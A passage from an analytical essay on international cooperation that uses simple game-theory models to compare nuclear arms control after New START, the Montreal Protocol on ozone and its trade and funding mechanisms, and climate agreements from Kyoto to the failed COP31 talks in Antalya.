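where w is the weight it gives to next year relative to this one. If w is 0.9, the agreement holds as long as detection takes no more than six years (0.9⁶ = 0.53) and fails if it takes seven (0.9⁷ = 0.48). New silos and submarines take years to build, and satellites can usually spot them well before they are ready. A secret store of warheads might escape notice for much longer.

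The calculation assumes that a year of undetected cheating does no lasting damage. That was roughly true for countries with thousands of warheads, because a rival that hid an extra hundred would still face devastating retaliation. Jervis argued more generally that states can trust each other more easily when they could withstand being cheated. In a world without nuclear weapons, a country that had hidden a hundred could dictate terms to everyone else. Large arsenals therefore make it easier to agree on limits but harder to agree on abolition. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country is sure it can retaliate, and they see no comparable plateau for AI.

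### From 70,300 warheads to 12,187

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025, since updated by the Federation of American Scientists) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the number of warheads worldwide fell by 83 per cent, from about 70,300 at the 1986 peak to 12,187 at the start of 2026. They add that officials often credit current or recent arms control agreements for the reduction, although the vast majority of it happened in the 1990s.

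Treaties and friendlier relations came at about the same time, so the totals alone can't show which mattered more. One episode suggests that expectations mattered a great deal. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two leaders signed no treaty on these cuts and arranged no inspections. This looks much more like the end of a perceptual dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma, but the Soviet Union was collapsing, and both leaders also wanted firmer control of scattered weapons.

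The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use has been rising. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that it rose by about 130 during 2025. The country estimates below come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

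| Country | Usable warheads, January 2025 | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Total including retired, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 60 |
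| **World** | **9,614** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

Russia accounts for 91 of the extra 131. Yet SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes the Russian stockpile as relatively stable, so part of that change may reflect revised estimates. SIPRI says China's arsenal is growing fastest. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now. By then it could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as either of them.

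### After New START

Later leaders undid much of the Cold War framework. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of breaking it, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. That left New START, which the two countries signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than half a century.

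Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same and did nothing to upset the balance, in particular by building up its missile defences. That condition was significant because the United States is planning a missile shield called Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. President Trump called the idea of keeping to the limits "good" but did not take it up. Washington wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused. Russia wanted any new agreement to count British and French weapons, according to a Reuters report carried by the Bulgarian site Fakti (2026) after American and Russian officials met in Geneva in February.

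Nothing has replaced New START. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and repeated the 1985 formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits, and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that it set no timetable. The five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

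### Checking, and the problem of a third power

*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, presents SALT as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of existential importance. The treaties show that enemies can limit weapons that threaten them both, but not that they can remove the threat, since the world still has thousands of usable warheads.

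Easy checking clearly helped, but cooperation continued after inspections stopped. In September 2022, more than two years after the last inspections, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, on 540 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Kristensen and colleagues now put Russia's deployed long-range warheads at 1,796, but this does not prove cheating, because they count bombs stored at bomber bases, which the treaty counted differently. Both sides still monitored each other by satellite, and neither had much to gain from slightly exceeding the limit.

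A rising third power is a more serious obstacle. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China have together, and Russia wants as many as the United States, Britain and France have together. Writing each country's arsenal as its initial, with B for Britain, the two demands are

U ≥ R + C and R ≥ U + B + F.

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≥ C + B + F, which is impossible as long as China, Britain or France has any warheads. The governments' real demands are vaguer, but they tend toward the same conflict. Jervis warned in 1978 that states cannot all be strong enough to hold off several others at once. The arithmetic matters less if a country needs only enough surviving warheads to retaliate, because it can then ignore much of what its rivals build.

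China's first nuclear test, in 1964, did not prevent SALT I, probably because its arsenal was tiny compared with the American and Soviet arsenals. China's arsenal is now large enough to affect what American planners think they need. But China added only about 20 warheads in 2025, so its growth can hardly explain why the United States turned down one more year of limits with Russia. Trump may have wanted to keep some pressure on Beijing, objected to the condition on missile defence, or preferred to be free to build more weapons. Outsiders may not learn which it was for decades, as with the 1955 talks.

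In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. No country would have to match another's total, and satellites could verify much of the freeze. But a freeze would fix China's arsenal at about a sixth of the American one. Trump told Fox News before the summit that China would want the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping the Chinese build-up, and that this was hard for him. Such a cut would still leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads to China's 620. China has traditionally insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, but Xi's statement at Shenzhen did not repeat that condition.

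## The ozone treaty: a case where cooperation worked

In September 1987, delegates from more than sixty countries met in Montreal to limit a group of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol, now includes every country in the world, and its members have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls. The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed three months later to scrap their intermediate-range missiles has since collapsed.

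An intact ozone layer is a global public good, so the usual argument implies that states would do too little to protect it. They cooperated instead, so either they found a way out of a prisoner's dilemma or they were never in one.

### From spray cans to Montreal

Refrigerator makers first adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because the alternatives were flammable or toxic. By the 1970s CFCs were mainly used as the propellant in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift slowly into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. Some CFCs last for a century or more, so the damage would continue long after production stopped.

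Americans used almost half the world's CFCs, and they reacted quickly to the theory that these chemicals destroy ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, told the Senate that the theory was "purely speculative", but shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs from most spray cans. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues that Americans reacted this way because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans is no great hardship. The second reason may help explain why people who gave presidents no credit for levees were willing to act on ozone.

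European governments thought the evidence was too weak to justify the cost. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. When the United States called for a worldwide ban on CFC sprays in 1983, it was asking other countries to accept a cost it had already paid, and the talks stalled.

In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. The following year, after American companies had made progress with safe substitutes for CFCs, DuPont endorsed an international limit. Sunstein considers its motives unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, the ozone hole was bad publicity, and DuPont probably expected to do better than its foreign rivals in the market for substitutes. European officials suspected that American firms had already developed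 some in secret.

At Montreal the Americans wanted a 95 per cent cut and the European Community wanted a freeze. They settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998. ICI soon saw that it could profit from substitutes too, and in London in 1990 the members agreed to phase out several CFCs by 2000.

### What acting alone was worth

The Reagan administration was divided over the treaty until its economists compared the costs with the benefits. The table gives the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars, as Sunstein reports them:

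| | US acts alone | All countries comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits to the US** | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| **Costs to the US** | 21 | 21 |
| **Net benefits** | 1,352 | 3,554 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The agency expected ozone loss to cause more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165, and it expected a 50 per cent cut in CFCs to reduce that number to 200,000.

The agency estimated that acting alone would have brought the United States benefits worth 65 times the cost. Even if it had overstated the benefits sixtyfold, they would still have exceeded the cost. If American cuts brought comparable benefits when other countries also made cuts, the United States was better off making them whatever the others did, which is the opposite of a prisoner's dilemma.

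The estimate covers almost 180 years and depends on a low discount rate. At 7 per cent a year, the rate Shulman and Thornley used, a death prevented a century from now counts for about a thousandth of one prevented today. A government with a high discount rate would have seen a much smaller benefit. So American officials gave real weight to later generations, although Sunstein points out that these were future Americans.

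The agency's forecasts of ozone loss also show why the United States still wanted a treaty:

| Ozone lost by | No controls | US acts alone | All countries comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2050** | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| **2100** | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

American cuts alone would have delayed the damage but hardly prevented it, because the agency expected other countries to emit more and more.

The decision was harder for many of those countries. Building on a 1997 Canadian study, Sunstein estimates the worldwide benefits from 1987 to 2060 at about $1.13 trillion and the costs at $235 billion. The ratio is only about five to one, partly because the estimate stops at 2060 and uses a value of about $1 million per life. If every country's cuts had this ratio of benefits to costs, a country would gain by acting alone only if it received at least a fifth of the benefits of its own cuts. Few countries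 could expect that, and those with mostly dark-skinned populations had less to fear from skin cancer. On these figures, most governments faced a free-rider problem, even if the American government did not.

### Why treaties tend to stay small

No world government can force a country to sign a treaty or stay in it. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, analysed what such treaties can achieve. (He is the economist who later ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg.)

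Suppose there are ten identical countries. Acting costs a country 2.5 and gives each of the ten, including the one that acts, a benefit of 1. A country that acts alone loses 1.5, so no country acts. Now suppose some countries form a treaty and act only if they gain as a group.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 4 |
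| 10 | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | no outsiders |

If only two members acted, they would lose by it, so a treaty needs at least three. A treaty of three holds together because if one member leaves, the other two stop acting, and the one that left gets 0 instead of 0.5.

The treaty doesn't depend on a fourth member. That country gets 1.5 by staying, but if it leaves, the other three keep acting and it gets 3 without acting itself. The treaty therefore stops at three members. The ten countries gain 22.5 between them, less than a third of the 75 they would gain if all of them acted. Each of the seven outsiders also gains six times as much as each member, so every country would rather let others form the treaty.

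Barrett's own models are more general than this one, but they also imply that self-enforcing treaties can achieve little more than countries would achieve without them. Patience doesn't help in the example, because the outsiders already know exactly what they gain by staying out.

### A penalty for staying out

The treaty can grow if its members make it costly to stay out. Suppose a treaty has k members and outsiders pay a penalty of p. A country that joins gets (k + 1) − 2.5, and one that stays out gets k − p. Joining is better when

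(k + 1) − 2.5 > k − p, or p > 1.5.

Once the penalty exceeds 1.5, every outsider gains by joining, however many members there are. All ten countries join, none wants to leave, and each gets 7.5 without ever incurring the penalty.

If the penalty is a trade ban, it hurts outsiders more as more countries join the treaty. Suppose each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.2. With seven members, the penalty is 1.4, which is too small to attract an eighth. With eight members, it is 1.6, and the last two countries gain by joining. As in a stag hunt, there are two stable outcomes, one with all ten countries in the treaty and one with only three.

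A rule about when the treaty takes effect can help countries get past this point. If no country has to act until eight have ratified, a country can ratify early without risking being one of only four or five that have to act.

The Montreal Protocol had all these features. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. It limited both production and consumption, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. It also banned members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with countries outside the treaty.

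*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains why outsiders believed the threat of a trade ban. A trade ban usually hurts the countries that impose it too, so others may doubt that they will carry it out. This ban would have kept CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty, which members wanted anyway. They did not need to impose it. The negotiators had also planned to ban goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, but experts decided this was impractical.

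Countries had more reason to accept the ban as the market open to those outside the treaty shrank. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point after which countries had little choice but to join. India, which had planned to expand its CFC industry, at first resisted.

Trade bans alone would have been a harsh way to bring in poorer countries. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90 per cent of the world's CFCs. The Protocol let developing countries increase their CFC use for ten years before they had to cut it. From 1990 it also had a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries paid for poorer ones to comply. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

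The example shows why rich countries might agree to this. Suppose one of the ten countries is less affected and values each country's action at 0.3 instead of 1. Acting costs it 2.5 and returns only 0.3, so it needs an incentive worth more than 2.2. The other nine each gain 1 from its action. If each pays 0.25, the country receives 2.25 and joins, and each of the nine is still 0.75 better off. None of them would pay the whole 2.25 alone to gain 1, so the fund works only if they can agree to share the bill.

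### Recovery and an illegal gas

KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. The atmosphere responds slowly because the old gases take decades to break down. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO)'s *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their concentration above Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared. WMO also sponsors a scientific assessment every four years. According to its summary of the 2022 edition, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep to current policies. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year.

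The size of the ozone hole in a single year can be misleading. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, while the 2026 hole was the largest in ten years, at 10.5 million square miles (27 million square kilometres). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that American government scientists blame the 2026 hole's size on an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole. They estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the atmosphere still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

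The treaty's most serious known breach involved CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, so emissions should have kept falling as old foam slowly leaked. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter after 2012, which pointed to new production. The next year another team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government had begun to crack down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

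The scientists detected the cheating without inspecting factories or relying on anyone's reports, because CFC-11 spreads through air that other countries can sample. Detection still took about six years. With the payoffs used at the start (5, 3 and 1), a player who can defect unnoticed for six rounds will cooperate only if it values each round at least 89 per cent as much as the one before. The Chinese case didn't test that threshold directly, since the cheaters seem to have been private firms, and their government had more to lose than to gain by protecting them.

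Some emissions are legal under the Protocol, which exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as raw material for other chemicals. Negotiators made this exemption because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that reality differs sharply from these assumptions. Closing this gap would require the members to agree on new rules, since better enforcement of the existing ones wouldn't reduce legal emissions.

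### Was there a dilemma to solve?

Sunstein argues that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma because countries had no incentive to defect. The United States had made large cuts before the treaty required any, and many other countries went further than the treaty demanded. He also contrasts American enthusiasm for the Montreal Protocol with the American rejection of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which would have cost the United States more than it gained, according to influential studies. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) replied that Sunstein underestimates a simpler difference, which is that far more activities cause climate change and need to be modified.

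Early cuts are weaker evidence than they seem that countries would have acted without the Protocol. Companies and governments that saw a treaty coming had reason to move before it bound them, as Sunstein himself acknowledges. He also accepts that some countries would have cut less, or not at all, without an agreement. In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) compared expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation, and rejected the claim that the Protocol merely formalized what countries would have done anyway.

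According to Elizabeth DeSombre, negotiators began talks when both the harm from ozone depletion and the cost of preventing it were uncertain. Barrett thinks protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

The two readings are compatible because cheap substitutes and good treaty design affect the same condition for joining. A country that pays c to act and receives b from its own action joins when the penalty for staying out exceeds c − b. In the ten-country example, the penalty must exceed 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. If cheaper substitutes reduce the cost to 1.2, a penalty of just over 0.2 is enough. If the cost falls below 1, every country acts without a treaty.

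For the United States, b was already much larger than c, so Sunstein is right that it faced no dilemma. Many other countries probably did, but the gap was small enough that trade restrictions and a fairly modest fund could close it. The treaty also helped make the substitutes cheap. DuPont was more eager to develop them once it could expect an international market, and American compliance cost even less than the $21 billion forecast. A government that waited for cheap substitutes before negotiating might have waited much longer.

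### The Kigali Amendment

Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members amended the Protocol in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFC use by 80 per cent by 2047. This could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Protocol had already done a lot for the climate, because CFCs are greenhouse gases too. Barrett cites a 2007 estimate that it had cut greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to.

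The amendment is a harder test of cooperation than the original treaty. Giving up HFCs doesn't protect a country's citizens from skin cancer, and most of the climate benefit goes to other countries. Yet 164 parties, including the United States, had ratified the amendment by 2025, according to WMO. They could build on the treaty's existing methods, including its fund and a ban, starting in 2033, on trading HFCs with non-parties. The substitutes are again fairly cheap, so this success doesn't show that the same methods would work for coal.

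Checking is less complete for HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, than it was for CFC-11. KT Press reports that air measurements of HFC-23 do not match the emissions countries declare, and nobody has yet explained the gap.

Money may be a bigger problem. The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the fund for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The fund received a record $965 million for the previous three years. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reported after the members' November 2026 meeting in Kigali that they had agreed on $695 million. That may be a misprint, since it has the same digits as $965 million. If it is correct, the fund will get little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate. Rich countries that insist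 on a smaller fund break no rule, and the trade ban does not apply to them.

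## Climate agreements from Kyoto to Antalya

After their success with ozone, governments tried the same approach to carbon dioxide, with a general convention first and a protocol with binding limits later. In 1992 they signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in which they agreed to keep greenhouse gases below a level that would dangerously disturb the climate. Rich countries also accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but American emissions in 2000 were well above their 1990 level.

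### Kyoto's targets

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on emissions. Industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. Developing countries had no targets, because they had done much less to cause the problem.

The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. President Clinton never asked it to ratify Kyoto, and President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001. Kyoto had no trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's, so the United States lost no markets by staying out.

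The penalty for members was weak too. A country that missed its target had to make up the excess plus 30 per cent in the next period, so 100 million tonnes of excess emissions by 2012 would require 130 million tonnes of extra cuts. But governments had yet to negotiate the next targets, so a country could ask for one that was 130 million tonnes looser to cancel this out. It could also refuse a new target or leave. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later without any penalty.

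All 36 countries that stayed committed to their Kyoto targets met them on paper, though nine had to buy credits from abroad. Some of the targets were very easy. Russia had promised only to stay at its 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut its emissions to about a third below that. When Kyoto's second period began in 2013, the countries with targets produced only about 15 per cent of the world's emissions.

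Governments had hoped to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol in Copenhagen in December 2009. Instead, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord under which countries would list targets of their own choosing. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others objected, so the conference "took note" of the accord without adopting it.

### Paris and self-set pledges

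The Paris Agreement of 2015 turned Copenhagen's improvised method into a treaty. It aims to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Each member must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, report on its progress and submit a stronger pledge every five years. The agreement does not oblige countries to achieve their pledges, and its compliance committee cannot punish them.

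A self-interested country joins a treaty when the penalty for staying out exceeds c − b, its cost of acting minus its own benefit. This condition, which also applied to the ozone treaty, helps to explain why almost every country signed the Paris Agreement. Kyoto fixed c for each rich country and had almost no penalty. Under Paris, each country chooses c for itself, so it can limit its pledge to cuts that are worth making for its own sake. Its c is then no greater than b, and it needs no penalty to join.

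However, such pledges may be small. Suppose there are ten countries, and each unit of emissions that one of them cuts is worth 1 to every country, including itself. Cutting *a* units costs a country *a*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A selfish country stops at one unit, because the next would cost it more than the 1 it would get back. If all ten do this, each gains 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If each cut ten units, each would gain 100 − 50 = 50. Even if all ten countries joined an agreement like Paris and kept their promises, they might make only a tenth of the cuts that would be best for them together.

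The negotiators hoped that governments would raise their pledges as they watched one another. This was reasonable if governments are in something like a stag hunt, where each will do more once it sees others doing more, but not if each prefers to free-ride whatever the others do.

Countries can also leave the Paris Agreement without penalty. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, and no other member penalized it.

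Governments took longer to agree on wording about fossil fuels. At the 2021 conference in Glasgow, a draft called for a phase-out of coal power without carbon capture, but governments changed this to a "phasedown" with no deadline (Goodfellow, *Chris Bowen should put COP voting reform on the table*, 2026). Two years later in Dubai, they called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". They set no timetable for individual countries, and emissions from fossil fuels still rose by between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

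### Cuts needed and cuts promised

Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' pledges with what their shared goal requires. The *Emissions Gap Report 2026* concludes that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.6°C. It therefore measures pledges against the "lowest possible" overshoot of 1.5°C, a path on which warming probably peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The table gives cuts relative to 2025, with UNEP's ranges in brackets.

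| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed for the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C** | 18% (15–36%) | 45% (30–60%) |
| **Needed to stay below 2°C** | 11% (0–23%) | 24% (9–51%) |
| **Promised in current pledges** | 5–8% | 11–15% |

The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. A 45 per cent cut would lower annual emissions by about 26 billion tonnes, while the pledges would lower them by between 6 and 9 billion. The pledges fall well short even of the central path to 2°C.

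Waiting has made the task harder. To follow the lowest overshoot path, countries would have to cut emissions by an average of 5.7 per cent a year until 2035. If they had started in 2019, cuts of 5.0 per cent a year would have been enough to keep to 1.5°C with almost no overshoot. Every five years at current emissions adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. The lowest overshoot path also depends on removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, which may not be possible.

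Governments are not on course to meet their pledges. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries meet their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets.

These are still lower than the projections made before Paris. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives the projection at the time of the agreement as 3 to 3.5°C. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, has claimed a larger improvement. According to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*, he said that Paris had helped bring the projection down from almost 5°C to 2.6°C. Measured from UNEP's starting point, the improvement is between 0.2 and 0.9°C, depending on which figures are compared. Some of it would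 have happened without the agreement, because solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and cheap electricity appeals even to governments that have no interest in the climate.

More recently, progress has been uneven:

| UNEP report | Current policies | Pledges met |
|---|---|---|
| **2024** | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| **2025** | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| **2026** | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

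PBL, the Dutch government's environmental research agency, notes in *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) that about 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025 came from changes in method. A co-author of the UNEP report said in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) that the outlook then worsened in 2026 because of the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions.

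Because the United States withdrew, UNEP stopped counting its pledge and used current American policy instead, so the gap between what countries promise and what they do appeared to narrow. There was otherwise little progress in closing the gap. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, partly because power companies burned more coal.

Emissions trends also differ between countries. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Global emissions growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since, but UNEP thinks it is too soon to say that emissions have peaked.

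### The veto in Antalya

The 31st annual conference of the climate convention's members, COP31, opened in the Turkish resort of Antalya on 9 November 2026, with Turkey presiding and Australia in charge of the negotiations. It was due to end on 20 November but ran until the 22nd, making it the longest such conference ever held. It was the first since Copenhagen to end without an overall political agreement.

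Turkey and Australia had proposed an "Antalya pact", two general decisions in addition to the conference's technical work. The final draft acknowledged that warming would exceed 1.5°C and called for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the energy people use by 2035, but did not mention fossil fuels by name. It also set a goal of capturing carbon on a scale of billions of tonnes by 2035, according to Goodfellow (2026), in *The COP We Need #7*.

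Saudi Arabia insisted that the COP31 text leave out fossil fuels and promote carbon capture, according to MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse* (2026), a Reuters report. The European Union and many countries at high risk from warming wanted the text to repeat the Dubai promise, but Saudi Arabia kept it out of the draft. When the presidency put the draft to the final session, the EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize were among those that rejected it and stopped its adoption, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*.

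Each side blames the other. Haitham Al Ghais, secretary general of the oil producers' organisation OPEC, insists that oil producers accepted the pact. His *What really happened at COP31?* points out that the pact referred to the whole Dubai agreement. Turkish officials told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the talks, said the Saudi position was that "these words must be out".

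These accounts may describe much the same offer, because a text that recalls the Dubai agreement without quoting it refers to the promise on fossil fuels indirectly but does not state it. Oil producers could accept such a text, but the EU could not.

It is also unclear how many countries wanted the stronger wording. Reuters reported that about 130 backed a letter asking for it. But Chatterjee and Kung (2026) wrote in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, for Third World Network, that groups that together include more than 100 developing countries did not support the request. Fewer than 200 countries take part, so both claims can be true only if some countries broke with their groups or the two reports describe different requests. Reuters says the letter asked for a mention of the transition, while Third World Network describes a more ambitious demand for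 a "roadmap" towards it.

Saudi Arabia had a lot to lose. According to The Straits Times' *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP31 failure* (2026), oil provided 52 per cent of the country's public income in the first nine months of 2026, and war in the region had damaged the industries meant to replace it. A free-rider would like other countries to stop burning oil, but an oil exporter would not, because they are its customers. If the Saudi government prefers continued oil sales to a cooler climate, its position is much closer to deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma, and promises that other countries will cut emissions make an agreement less attractive to it.

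### How consensus became the rule

The climate convention's members decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule. Since their first conference, in 1995, they have applied the draft procedures without rule 42, which covers voting. According to Super's *Por que a COP31 terminou sem acordo?* (2026), Saudi Arabia and other oil producers have blocked that rule from the start.

The veto is not quite absolute. In 2010 the Mexican president of the conference declared a decision adopted over Bolivia's objection. A president is much less likely to overrule the EU or Saudi Arabia, so in practice a veto is more effective when the country using it is powerful or has many allies.

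Suppose countries are negotiating by consensus over a text that could range from 0 (nothing about fossil fuels) to 10 (a dated phase-out). Saudi Arabia prefers no agreement to any text above 3, and the EU prefers no agreement to any text below 5. No text satisfies both, so there will be no agreement, even if 150 other countries would accept anything from 2 to 8. If the EU were willing to accept a 2, the result would be between 2 and 3. This second case is roughly what happened at the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, where the dissatisfied countries accepted a text that didn't name fossil fuels. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records that Brazil then promised to write a roadmap for the transition away from fossil fuels on its own initiative.

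In Antalya, Panama asked for a way to replace consensus with a simple majority. Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP we need* that Papua New Guinea and Mexico have also proposed an amendment to allow voting, but that the conference set it aside on the first day. The basic difficulty, as Bowen pointed out, is that countries "also need consensus to change consensus". Miljö & Utveckling's *Efter Cop31* reports that the European Commission will draft reforms, while the Arab Group considers consensus the only way forward.

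Majority voting would help less than its supporters hope. In the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, the vote saved the shared pool because its result bound all five players. Under the Paris Agreement, a country that lost a vote would still set its own pledge. A majority in Antalya could have adopted a text that included the words "fossil fuels", but this would not have obliged any country to burn less. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already controls, and the new limits bind every member, but this is possible because leaving the treaty is expensive.

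The collapse did not paralyse the rest of the conference. Countries reached agreement on 36 agenda items, according to the Turkish presidency. The main ones were:

- a move of the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with warming, from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement, with a 17-member board
- further work on the indicators by which countries will measure their adaptation to climate change
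- a programme of talks on climate finance in 2027 and 2028
- a three-year extension of work on a "just transition" for workers and communities, and a plan to set up a mechanism for it in stages
- guidance on international carbon markets

The conference also reviewed the fund for loss and damage, which had received requests for about $2.8 billion from 119 countries. Chatterjee and Kung list further decisions on technology, national adaptation plans and the aim of making finance flows consistent with climate goals.

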